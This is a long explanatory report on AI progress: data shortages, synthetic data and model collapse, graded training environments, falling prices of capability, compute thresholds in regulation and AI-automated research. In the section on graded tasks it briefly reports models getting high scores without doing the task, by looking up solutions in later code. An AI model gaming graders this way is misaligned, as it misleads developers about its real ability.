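So far the data shortage seems to be arriving a little later than forecast. To reach the limit of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, training compute would have to grow 53-fold from Astra's, which would take until late 2029 at 3.7-fold a year, the average since GPT-4. With fivefold overtraining, the limit is about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and training compute would reach it in early 2028 at the same rate. Developers have also moved compute away from text. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* reports that reinforcement learning now takes up most training compute. If it took up half of Astra's, the model would need 40 trillion tokens of text instead of 56 trillion.

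The shortage will probably be gradual. On the illustrative figures above, there are about 100 trillion tokens of good public text, not counting repetition, and a training run of Astra's size would need more than half of them. A developer can repeat the best text or accept worse text, but both make each additional token less useful.

### Repeating the same text

How far the stock of text will go depends on how many times developers can usefully train on it. In 2023, experiments by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that training on the same text up to four times was nearly as good as training on new text, but the benefit fell quickly after that (cited in Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, 2026).

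Kim and colleagues asked what a developer should do with unlimited compute but only 200 million tokens of training text. With standard methods, making too many passes over the text or using too large a model made results worse, because the model memorised the text. Results improved when they discouraged memorising with a much stronger penalty on large parameter values, up to 30 times the usual setting, and when they trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. They estimate that the two changes together could match the best result of standard repetition with about a fifth of the data. In a separate test on mathematical text, their method did better with 4 billion tokens than ordinary training did with 73 billion.

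Using text five times as efficiently allows a compute-optimal run to use 25 times as much compute, equivalent to about two and a half years of growth at 3.7-fold a year. But the experiments used datasets that were tiny by frontier standards, and Kim and colleagues had to extrapolate to larger ones.

### Private data and expert work

Much more text exists out of public view. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms together hold about a quadrillion tokens (1,000 trillion), and that messaging apps hold about as many. Adding both to the indexed web would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half, because demand grows so quickly. Developers also couldn't use most of this text. Training on private messages would gravely violate users' privacy and would probably lead to lawsuits. The text is also likely to be lower in quality than ordinary web pages, and rival companies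 hold different parts of it.

Paying people to write ordinary text is not a solution either. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

AI companies instead pay for small amounts of expert work. The largest suppliers include Mercor, which hires doctors, lawyers and other professionals to write and assess training material. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier, and 91% of that came from companies that build AI models, according to a report by The Information cited in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). About two-thirds of Mercor's revenue goes to the experts. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a Forbes estimate that the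 six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms.

Records of people working are valuable too. 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports that in China a single record of a user's actions in an app can sell for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440), and a complete recording of a work task for about 10,000 yuan. A friend at the developer DeepSeek advised one founder with a profitable AI app to stop making products and sell data.

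The supply of expert data is growing, but there is little reason to expect its unit cost to fall the way the cost of computation does. Better chips don't make an hour of a surgeon's time cheaper. As models improve, developers may also need more skilled and more expensive people to correct them.

Owners of useful data and software are also restricting access. Amazon has sued the AI company Perplexity over a shopping agent and blocked most AI agents from its site, according to Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the training-data industry for Epoch AI. Other companies have made deals, as Shopify and Stripe have with OpenAI, but large developers can negotiate these more easily than universities can. Data suppliers charge four to five times as much for an exclusive sale, which keeps the material from everyone else. Collecting private material is also risky. A leak of four terabytes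 of data from Mercor led to a class-action lawsuit and prompted Meta to suspend work with the company.

### Text written by models

Models can produce far more text than people can. OpenAI's models reportedly wrote about 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. But a model trained on another model's text may learn that model's mistakes and miss whatever the text left out.

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) used a small language model to demonstrate the danger of training on model-generated text. They trained it on real articles, had it write a dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. Later models predicted real text less well and produced sentences that the first model would never have written. The researchers call this degeneration model collapse.

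When models train on text generated by earlier models, rare material disappears first. Suppose one sentence in a million mentions a certain disease. A sample of a million sentences has a 37% chance of not mentioning it, and if a model learns only from that sample, later models trained only on its output can't learn about the disease either. Keeping some real data helps a great deal. When Shumailov and colleagues included a random 10% of the original articles in every round of training, the models got only slightly worse.

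Many of the bleakest results on model collapse assume that developers discard all their old data after each round of training. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that no leading developer works this way, since companies keep their real data and add synthetic data to it. They also found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. When an image generator's error doubled over five rounds and then levelled off, one group of researchers called this collapse because the error had risen, while another disagreed because it had stopped rising. Schaeffer and colleagues still consider the loss of rare material a real threat.

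Xie and Hu (2026) are more worried, and warn in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* that even a small share of synthetic data can start a collapse. But developers can use the remedies they review, which are to keep adding real data, keep its share high, and filter out synthetic text. A model may even be able to learn safely from synthetic data alone. In the mathematical analysis of *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026), such a model doesn't collapse if the model that wrote its data learned only from stable sources, such as a fixed body of real data.

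The largest experiment on the question found that synthetic text is useful for training, but only to a limited extent. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 language models on different mixtures of web pages and synthetic text. With large amounts of data, models trained on one-third rewritten web pages and two-thirds ordinary ones reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on ordinary pages alone. Rewritten pages by themselves were no better than ordinary pages, and newly generated "textbooks" by themselves were clearly worse. Models trained on some mixtures containing textbooks showed signs of model collapse, while those trained with rewritten pages did not.

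Rewriting pages takes little compute, because a generator with about 8 billion parameters did as well as larger ones. But a rewritten page presumably contains few facts that weren't in the original, so rewriting makes existing knowledge easier to learn without adding much to it.

Ordinary programs can also generate endless data without a language model. Stern and colleagues trained models on strings of matching brackets and grids of symbols that change according to fixed rules before showing them any language, hoping they would pick up general habits of reasoning. When total compute was fixed, none of these beat repeated passes over 100 million tokens of real text.

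### Tasks that a computer can grade

Reinforcement learning needs tasks instead of text. Each task has an instruction and a grader that scores the model's attempts. The model works in an environment, such as a copy of a website or a folder of code. In one of Barber and Denain's examples, the environment is an imitation of Airbnb, the task is to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city, and the grader checks the answer.

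More than 35 companies now sell such environments, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. Barber and Denain's interviewees gave similar prices for tasks:

| Item | Typical cost |
|---|---|
| Copy of an ordinary website | $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| One task with a grader | $200 to $2,000 |
| Compute to train on one task | $2,400 |

The last figure comes from Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*. It assumes a model attempts a task 64 times, using 500,000 tokens per attempt at $15 per million, which costs $480. Using the task in five training runs brings the total to $2,400. Mechanize sells tasks, so it has an interest in persuading developers that good ones are worth paying for.

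Anthropic reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year. At $200 to $2,000 per task, $1 billion would buy 500,000 to five million tasks. OpenAI's research compute alone was projected to cost about $19 billion in 2026, so for now graded tasks add a fairly small amount to the cost of a frontier model.

Unlike good text, these tasks stop being useful once a model gets good enough at them. The training method compares several attempts at the same task, so a model learns nothing if all of them succeed or all of them fail. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2% or 3%, and one suggested dropping a task once the rate reached around 70%. As a model improves, developers therefore have to replace some tasks with harder ones.

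Good training data is harder to buy than large amounts of data. Models often get high scores without doing the task, for example by looking up the solution in a later version of the code. One founder of a company that makes training environments said that finding experts was easier than managing them and checking their work. Even well-known tasks can be faulty. OpenAI stopped using the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and 59.4% of the 138 problems checked had serious flaws, according to 虎嗅网. Chinese developers have started measuring whether the data they buy improves their models, and have blacklisted some suppliers.

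### How a model helps to train its successor

A model can generate training data that is better than its average output if there is a reliable way to select the best of it. 80,000 Hours describes asking a model to solve 100,000 mathematics problems, keeping only the correct solutions, and training the next model on them. That model can solve harder problems, and its solutions can be used to train the one after. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games in a similar way by playing against itself, where the rules of the game determined who had won.

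The check keeps this from being circular, and it has to be very accurate when problems are hard. Suppose a model solves 5% of a set of problems, and the checker accepts every correct solution but also 1% of the wrong ones. About 16% of the accepted solutions are wrong. If the checker accepts 10% of the wrong solutions, about two-thirds of the accepted ones are wrong, and the next model trains mostly on wrong solutions.

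Mathematics and programming suit this method because a computer can check a numerical answer, verify a formal proof or run a program's tests at almost no cost. But these checks may miss some of what matters. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many programs pass the same tests even though some are much better designed than others.

Data for checkable skills therefore gets easier to obtain as models improve. 80,000 Hours argues that this method "largely solves the data bottleneck" that might have halted the growth of initial training. That seems right for mathematics, but whether it holds for AGI depends on how much of AGI's work resembles mathematics.

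### Skills without a cheap check

Most jobs include work that nobody can grade quickly. A manager may wait two years to find out whether a new product was a good idea, and even then won't know how much the decision contributed to the result. Much of the reasoning behind such decisions happens in unrecorded conversations. As a result, there is no quick way to grade this work for reinforcement learning and no good record of it for a model to imitate. If AGI has to do this work, training on more mathematics problems may produce a very capable assistant that still can't do most people's jobs.

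Running many attempts at once doesn't remove the delay. A developer could have 64 copies of a model each start a year-long project, but would still wait a year for the scores.

Models seem to be improving at messy work anyway. OpenAI's o1 got better at legal reasoning even though OpenAI doesn't appear to have trained it specifically for law, and METR found similar rates of progress on the messier tasks in its suite, according to 80,000 Hours. Models can also grade work that has no definite answer, since judging a plan is often easier than making one. As people use agents for real work, developers will get more records of which projects succeed.

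This reply shows that training on checkable tasks transfers to other work, but not that it transfers far enough. METR's messier tasks are still mostly software tasks, and when models designed evaluations for METR's staff, the staff found none of them useful. The arithmetic above also applies to grading by models, because a grader that is wrong 10% of the time can accept so many bad solutions to a hard problem that they outnumber the few good ones.

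Physical work has a different problem, because a robot can't practise faster than real time outside a simulation. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the world's online video is equivalent to about 1,350 trillion tokens of text, but a video of a plumber doesn't record how hard the plumber turns the wrench. The difficulty of collecting physical data matters for the definition of AGI in OpenAI's Charter, but much less for LEAP's, which excludes physical work.

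### How little data people need

People acquire these skills without millions of graded attempts, so some method of learning from much less data must exist. People appear to have far better sample efficiency than models, meaning they learn more from each example. Stern and colleagues cite estimates that a person may learn from an amount of language comparable to 50 to 100 million tokens. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on 15 trillion tokens, 150,000 to 300,000 times as many.

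The comparison exaggerates the gap, because Llama 3 learned about far more subjects than any person knows, and a child also learns from seeing, touching and being corrected. Evolution may explain some of the remaining gap, since it gave people brains already suited to language. Stern and colleagues found a faint parallel in models. Training models on brackets or grids first, without reducing the amount of text they then saw, helped when that text was 50 or 100 million tokens, but the advantage had disappeared by a billion tokens.

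Large gains in sample efficiency would matter most for the skills that are hardest to check. A model that could learn a job from a few years of one company's records wouldn't need a million recordings of people doing it, and could keep learning from its own mistakes after release. The stock of public text would also stop being a limit.

The known ways to save data don't come close to this, and they use more compute. Kim and colleagues' fivefold saving, for example, relies on training many models on the same text. Cheaper computation can therefore make up for part of a shortage of text, but it can't supply a record of work that nobody has written down.

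## The falling cost of a fixed level of capability, and who can afford it

Better chips, algorithms and data should together lower the cost of a fixed level of capability, and prices are the most direct way to check. Most of the evidence is about running AI, because companies publish what they charge for it. There is less evidence about training, since few people have a reason to train an old model again.

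### The price of a benchmark score

In *The plunging price of thought*, written for Epoch AI, Roodman (2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching a given benchmark score since 2023, based on the cheapest model that could reach it at each date. Across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess, the price fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

Some prices fell much faster. In January 2025 OpenAI released a reasoning model that could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026). The price fell 725-fold, or more than 80-fold a year.

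The price of a given level of capability falls fastest just after a model first reaches it. At first the price drops by 66% a quarter, which would be 75-fold over a year. Two years later it is dropping by 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company with a new ability can charge a premium until competitors catch up.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, found a slower fall of 5- to 10-fold a year. They counted the tokens each model used on a benchmark and multiplied them by the lowest price that any company charged, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. Then they fitted the equation

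ln(price) = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × ln(score / (1 − score)) + *β*₂ × year

The score term holds quality constant, so *β*₂ is the yearly change in log price among models that perform equally well. For GPQA Diamond, *β*₂ was estimated at −1.67, which means the price fell by a factor of *e*^1.67, or 5.3, every year. The price fell by a factor of 11.7 a year for competition mathematics and 4.7 for software engineering, though the software estimate comes from so few models that prices may not have fallen at all.

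Counting tokens matters because reasoning models write so many of them. If a new model's listed price per token is half that of an old one, but it writes six times as many tokens, each answer costs three times as much.

These estimates leave out any model that an earlier one beat on both price and score. A buyer looking for value would ignore such models, but excluding them removes the clearest cases of no progress. When Gundlach and colleagues included every model, the price of a given GPQA Diamond score fell 3.8-fold a year instead of 5.3-fold. Among all open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, it fell only 1.2-fold a year, and the interval around that estimate includes the possibility that it didn't fall at all.

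### Margins, competition and subsidies

A price can fall without any improvement in technology. If a model costs $1 to run and the company's margin is 75%, customers pay $4. If competition reduces the margin to 50%, the price halves to $2, even though the model still costs $1 to run. This can't continue for long, because even cutting a margin from 90% to zero would lower the price only tenfold, less than one year's fall at Roodman's rate. But over a year or two, shrinking margins can account for much of a measured decline.

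Gundlach and colleagues used open-weight models to estimate how much. Any company with suitable chips can run an open-weight model and sell access to it, so competition should keep the price close to the cost. They attributed the slower fall in open-weight prices to technology, and the rest of the overall fall to competition. They then divided out the improvement in hardware:

| Yearly fall in price | GPQA Diamond | Competition mathematics |
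|---|---|---|
| Total | 5.3× | 11.7× |
| From lower margins | 1.2× | 2.5× |
| From cheaper hardware | 1.4× | 1.4× |
| From algorithms and everything else | 3.2× | 3.3× |

The hardware figure is slightly too high because it is based on a 30% fall in cost, but a 30% improvement in performance per dollar lowers cost by only 23%. Correcting this would raise the estimated contribution of algorithms to about 3.5-fold.

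Either number is close to the threefold yearly gain that forecasters assume for training, but this is weak evidence for that assumption. Gundlach and colleagues measured the efficiency of running models, their intervals run from about 1.4-fold to 8-fold, and they count better training data and small models that learned from larger ones as "algorithms".

Investors can also hold prices below cost. Nils Lehr, commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, pointed out that AI companies make large losses, so part of the fall in prices may come from a growing subsidy to users. Companies that only host other developers' open-weight models probably have less reason to sell at a loss, which is another advantage of using their prices.

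### The market as a whole

Prices have fallen much more slowly for buyers who don't keep switching to the cheapest adequate model. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built a hedonic index from 21,024 list prices. The index relates price to quality across all the models on sale and tracks the price of constant quality from month to month. Between January 2025 and July 2026, this price fell by about 40% a year, with an interval of 10% to 59%.

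The prices of existing models fell only about 7% a year. Nearly all the improvement came from new models that did more for similar money. Half of it came in two months, February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 mini entered the index. Zhu found no fall from January to July 2026.

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) gives a faster decline of 71% a year, using a similar index that weights models by usage. The prices of existing models, weighted the same way, rose about 11% a year because the companies behind two popular models ended their introductory prices.

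Falls of 40% and 71% a year are factors of 1.7 and 3.4, but they don't contradict Roodman's factor of 13. Roodman follows a buyer who wants one fixed score as cheaply as possible, whereas many buyers stay near the frontier and pay about the same as before for a better model. Zhu looked for a fall in the price of a completed task and couldn't establish one. However, Zhu had token counts only from the summer of 2026 and covered 14 of the 87 models on Epoch's price frontier, so the result doesn't test Epoch's figure.

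Zhu's check of the benchmarks raises a more serious problem for all these estimates. Six of the nine benchmarks Zhu could check showed a pattern that would appear if models had seen the questions in training. Dropping those six left the ranking of models almost unchanged, but under two of three statistical treatments it roughly halved the measured effect of rising capability on the price index. Some of the apparent fall in the price of a capability may therefore only reflect models' familiarity with the test questions.

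How fast prices fall could make a big difference to when a system counts as AGI. Under LEAP's definition, a system counts only if it costs at most five times as much as human labor. Suppose the first system that can do the work costs 500 times as much as human labor. Its price would have to fall 100-fold, which would take 1.8 years at 13-fold a year, 2.9 years at 5-fold a year, and nine years at Zhu's rate.

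The first AGI may well be that expensive, because the best models have become more expensive to run. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the record-setting model on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year. When they held the price constant, scores on GPQA Diamond improved only about half as fast. OpenAI's o3, at its highest setting, cost about $3,000 per task on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

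### Retraining GPT-2

The best evidence on the cost of *building* a fixed capability comes from GPT-2, a language model that people have retrained repeatedly since OpenAI announced it in February 2019. OpenAI trained it on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 168 hours, which cost about $43,000 at Google's price at the time of $8 per chip per hour. OpenAI at first withheld the largest version, which could only work if the model was hard to copy. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues released their own version, described in *OpenGPT-2*, before OpenAI published the original.

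Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, later took up retraining GPT-2 as a project. In July 2024 it took 24 hours on eight H100 chips and cost $672, according to Best of AI's *Let's reproduce GPT-2 (1.6B)* (2024). Karpathy's *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100* (2026) reports that by January 2026, a three-hour run on eight H100s, costing $73, was enough to beat GPT-2's average score on 22 benchmarks.

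The record kept falling. Karpathy's *nanochat* project page lists a run on March 4 that took about two hours and cost $48. RepoPilot reports a 1.65-hour run ten days later, which would cost about $40 at the same hourly rate.

| Date | Cost of matching GPT-2 | Total fall since 2019 | Average fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | $43,000 | | |
| July 2024 | $672 | 64× | 2.2× |
| January 2026 | $73 | 590× | 2.5× |
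| March 4, 2026 | $48 | 900× | 2.6× |
| March 14, 2026 | $40 | 1,100× | 2.7× |

Karpathy's own estimate, which Willison (2026) quotes, is also 2.5-fold a year, and he thinks further improvements are quite possible. The cost has fallen more than fivefold a year since July 2024, but some of that came from easy improvements, because Karpathy hadn't fully tuned the 2024 version.

Karpathy credits better chips, software, algorithms and data. If hardware alone cut the cost of training by a factor of 1.3 each year, the other three together cut it by a factor of about 1.9, well short of the usual estimate of 3. A smaller gain isn't surprising for such a small model, since the largest known gains from algorithms appear mainly in large training runs.

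The cost of training other small models has fallen faster. Pilz and colleagues cite an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train to 93% accuracy in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of about 3.8-fold a year. METR (2026) describes a contest to train the smallest version of GPT-2 as quickly as possible. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records, each with a new version of the training code, and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. The time fell 6.6-fold a year, although METR warns that training a model with 124 million parameters is probably very different from training one with over 100 billion.

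### Ten years at these rates

A common forecast combines a 1.3-fold yearly improvement in hardware with a threefold improvement in algorithms. The cost of a fixed capability then falls 3.9-fold a year. Over ten years it falls by a factor of

3.9¹⁰ ≈ 814,000

A system that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $1,200 in 2036, roughly the price of a laptop.

The cost of training GPT-2 shows how large the error in such an extrapolation can be. If it had fallen 3.9-fold a year from $43,000 in 2019, it would have been about $3 by January 2026, but Karpathy paid $73. At GPT-2's actual rate of 2.5-fold a year, the billion-dollar system would still cost about $105,000 in 2036.

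Any error in the yearly rate grows enormously over a decade. All the rates below combine 1.3-fold for hardware with a published or implied estimate for algorithms:

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Fall in cost per year | Fall over ten years | New cost of a $1 billion system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6×, from retraining public recipes and data | 2.1× | 1,500× | $660,000 |
| 1.9×, from GPT-2 | 2.5× | 9,500× | $105,000 |
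| 3×, the usual assumption | 3.9× | 814,000× | $1,200 |
| 6×, from frontier benchmark scores | 7.8× | 830 million× | $1.20 |

Sixfold annual gains are unlikely to last until 2036, because they would cut the cost of training today's best models to $1.20. Even threefold annual gains would be hard to sustain. Over ten years they would reduce a run of 10²⁷ FLOP to 1.7 × 10²² FLOP, less than GPT-3 took in 2020. Under the Chinchilla rule for balancing model size and training text, the model would shrink from about 2.9 trillion parameters to 12 billion. A model 240 times smaller may not have room for all the information the larger one holds.

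The switch to transformers and the Chinchilla correction also can't be repeated, and both helped most at large scale. To keep lowering the cost of a fixed capability, later improvements would have to work on smaller and smaller training runs.

If the billion-dollar system also needed $50 million of work from doctors, lawyers and engineers, that work would soon be most of the system's cost, because better chips cut the cost of computing but not of this work. This wouldn't happen if later developers could reuse the work or have models do it.

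Still, even the slowest rate in the table makes a fixed level of capability 1,500 times cheaper in a decade. That is enough for a well-funded laboratory or a small firm to afford what only the largest companies could afford at the start of the decade.

### Who gets a capability first

Pilz and colleagues describe an access effect, in which falling costs bring a capability within reach of smaller budgets. This can take many years. Suppose a large investor has $1 billion to spend, a mid-sized company has $10 million and an individual has $10,000, and a new capability costs $1 billion. The large investor can build it at once. If the cost falls 3.9-fold a year, the mid-sized company can afford it after 3.4 years and the individual after 8.5. If it falls 2.5-fold a year, the rate for GPT-2, the company waits 5 years and the individual 12.6.

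The performance effect helps the large investor. By the time the mid-sized company has the capability, better chips and algorithms give the investor 100 times as much effective compute for the same billion dollars. If the investor's budget has also grown 3.5-fold a year, as the cost of the largest training runs has, it has about 7,000 times as much.

How much this lead matters depends on the work. Some abilities, such as three-digit addition in language models, appear quite suddenly as models grow, and the large investor may have a temporary monopoly on them. In trading or litigation, even a slight advantage can be worth a great deal because the aim is to beat an opponent. An AGI a year out of date could still do useful accounting, but it might lose money to a newer one on the stock market.

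### How far cheap models trail the frontier

Smaller groups can download open-weight models instead of building their own. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics chip, the kind sold for gaming, trail the frontier by a year or less. This holds on several measures, including GPQA, ratings by human users, and a broad test of knowledge.

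The gap almost disappeared in 2024 but reopened in 2025, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI. The report also gives ratings from March 2026, which are based on people comparing two models' answers. Anthropic's best model had 1,503 points, and the best from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' parameters, had 1,424. By the usual formula for such ratings, a 79-point lead means that people would prefer Anthropic's model about 61% of the time.

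Open models may already be the better choice for buyers who care about cost. In November 2025, Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the best-value models on GPQA Diamond at low and moderate prices were open, while closed models had the lowest error rates.

A one-year lag might not apply to AGI. Frontier models use more and more computation for each answer, and a home computer might take days to do work that a data center finishes in minutes. Developers could also stop publishing their best models, or governments could forbid them to publish. And a model that matches last year's frontier on benchmarks may be more than a year behind on real work.

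Distillation, or training a smaller model on a stronger one's answers, is one likely reason that followers stay close to the leaders. The smaller model learns from worked solutions instead of having to extract the same skills from a huge number of web pages. The answers cost much less than training the stronger model did. At $15 per million tokens, ten billion tokens of answers cost $150,000.

A company can restrict suspicious accounts or hide its model's reasoning, but it can't easily sell answers to the public without letting competitors learn from them. Nobody has published a good estimate of how much of the followers' progress comes from learning this way. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that distillation helps explain why prices fall fastest at high scores (31-fold a year in the top band of GPQA Diamond scores, compared with 1.7-fold in the lowest), but they didn't measure its effect.

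If distillation is important, the second AGI would look cheaper to build than it was, because its apparent cost would leave out what someone else paid for the model it learned from.

### What the price of a training run leaves out

The final training run can be a small part of the cost of developing a model. Karpathy's $73 covers three hours of computation, but not his time or the experiments that failed. He notes that an idea sometimes needs several attempts before anyone can tell whether it works. He tested many ideas on models that train in about five minutes, but some that helped those models did not improve the larger one.

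The bill also excludes the cost of other people's work. The largest single improvement on the project's list, from 2.76 hours to 2.02, came from switching to a dataset that Nvidia had prepared, which Karpathy could use without paying what it had cost to make.

Even the cost of computation depends on how a developer rents the chips. The run that normally costs $48 costs about $15 on spare capacity that the cloud company can take back at short notice. This threefold difference is larger than the average yearly fall in the cost of reaching GPT-2's level of capability.

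At a large AI company the hidden costs are far larger, because experiments can use more compute than the final run and the company has to pay its staff. Testing is also getting expensive. Gundlach and colleagues found that running some models on a single software benchmark now costs thousands of dollars, a serious expense for a small university group.

Later groups can skip some of the experiments, but the first group to build AGI would have to pay for the whole research program. Cheaper computation lowers the cost of each experiment, but doesn't by itself reduce the number of experiments or people needed.

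### Why limits on training compute wear out

Some laws and proposals use training compute as a rough proxy for capability, partly because a developer can estimate it before training begins. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

Better algorithms weaken such limits. If efficiency grows by a factor of *a* each year, a government that wants the same capability to stay above the threshold has to lower it from *L* to

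*L* / *a*ᵗ

after *t* years. For a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, the result after five years depends heavily on *a*:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Threshold needed after five years |
|---|---|
| 1.6× | 9.5 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 3× | 4.1 × 10²² FLOP |
| 16×, the median estimate for catching up | 9.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP |

The lowest of these is less than the 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP that Karpathy used in his GPT-2 run. Such models are, in Karpathy's words, "a bit like talking to a kindergartener", but a government that lowered its threshold this quickly would end up regulating the hobbyists who train them.

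Cheaper chips cause a different problem, because a fixed compute threshold would cover more developers as prices fall. If a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs $100 million and price-performance improves by 35% a year, the same run costs about $22 million after five years. Meanwhile, the capability that originally worried legislators would become available below the threshold.

A threshold on training compute also misses some capabilities. A distilled model can stay below the threshold even if the model it learned from was far above it. A developer can let a model use more computation when it answers instead of during training. Someone who downloads an open-weight model doesn't need to train anything. Specialised models can also be dangerous at small scale. Pilz and colleagues point out that AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of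 GPT-3's total, and that similar biological tools could help people develop weapons.

A fixed threshold still works reasonably well for finding the companies at the frontier, where most new capabilities of general-purpose models are likely to appear first. Pilz and colleagues think that overseeing these companies can address the most severe risks, at least for a time. The companies could warn governments about a dangerous ability and use their models to prepare defences, for example by finding flaws in software before weaker models can exploit them. This may not help in biotechnology, where attacking could be much easier than defending. Even for software, defenders would have at most about a year to prepare if open models on consumer hardware continue to trail the frontier by a year or less.

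## Whether further progress gets harder

Falling costs make existing capabilities easier to reproduce, but someone has to invent AGI first. If each improvement in chips or algorithms takes more research than the last, price-performance and algorithmic efficiency can keep growing at their current rates only if the amount of research grows too.

### More researchers for the same progress

The best-known evidence that progress gets harder comes from computer chips. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, treat growth as the product of two factors:

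growth rate = effective number of researchers × research productivity

Moore's law makes research productivity simple to calculate, because chip density doubled about every two years for decades. If more researchers produce the same growth rate, each must be contributing less. Bloom and colleagues found that maintaining that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity in semiconductors fell by about 6.8% a year, according to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), so it halved roughly every ten years. The economists found the same pattern across a range of industries, products and firms.

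Chips kept improving because the industry hired enough researchers to make up for their falling productivity. AI companies have been hiring much faster. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Karthik Tadepalli of the research group GovAI, cites estimates that staff numbers have grown about 2.3-fold a year at OpenAI, and about 2.4-fold a year across AI laboratories since late 2022. At 2.3-fold a year, a workforce grows 18-fold in three and a half years, growth that took the chip industry about four decades.

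The compute that researchers use for experiments has grown too, though nobody outside the companies has good data on its growth. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. On that assumption, research compute grew as fast as training compute, about fivefold a year. But Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's experiments used more compute than its final training runs that year, so even the starting level is uncertain.

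Effort rose steeply during the recent speed-up in AI capabilities, so the speed-up is not evidence that advances are taking less effort. Headcount can't keep growing 2.3-fold a year for long. At that rate, a company of 1,000 people would employ about four million after ten years.

### A model of research output

Economists often describe research with an equation that allows for both duplicated work and harder problems. For AI algorithms, it is

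growth rate of *A* = *δ* × *S*^*λ* × *A*^(−*β*)

- *A* is algorithmic efficiency.
- *S* is research input, such as the number of researchers at work.
- *λ*, between 0 and 1, is how well people work in parallel. If *λ* is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, doubling the speed takes four times as many, because they duplicate each other's work.
- *β*, which is above zero, is how quickly ideas get harder to find. If *β* is 1, the same research produces half the growth rate once efficiency has doubled.
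- *δ* is a constant that sets the units.

For efficiency to grow at a steady rate, *S*^*λ* has to rise as fast as *A*^*β*. The ratio *λ*/*β*, which forecasters call *r*, is then the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research input (all the research done so far) doubles.

Suppose efficiency doubles every year. If *r* is 0.5, research input has to quadruple every year to keep this up. If *r* is 1, it has to double, and if *r* is 2, it has to grow by about 40%. Ideas get harder to find in all three cases. If research input stops growing, progress slows whatever *r* is, because doubling the cumulative total takes as much work as researchers have already done in the field's whole history.

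A field can have a high *r* even when its research productivity is falling rapidly. Over forty-odd years, the chip industry multiplied its researchers by 18, a little over four doublings, while chip density doubled about 21 times. That makes *r* about five. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives similar figures for the cost of computation, about five for graphics chips and seven for hardware over a longer period, but warns that both may be too high.

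### When AI does the research

An *r* of 1 is a threshold only if AI can do the research itself. On a fixed number of chips, doubling efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers, so *S* grows in proportion to *A*. The growth rate is then proportional to *A*^(*λ* − *β*), which rises over time if *λ* is larger than *β*, that is, if *r* is above 1.

Forethought illustrates this with an imaginary company whose chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. The first doubling of efficiency takes two papers. In one version, each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, which corresponds to an *r* of about 0.63. In the other, it takes 1.5 times as many, which corresponds to an *r* of about 1.7.

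| AI researchers | Papers needed, *r* = 0.63 | Months | Papers needed, *r* = 1.7 | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

With the lower *r*, each doubling takes 50% longer than the one before. With the higher *r*, each takes three-quarters as long as the one before, so any number of doublings would take no more than eight months in total. If *r* stayed constant, efficiency would become infinite in the eighth month, but *r* would fall as algorithms approached the best that the hardware allowed, and progress would slow down again.

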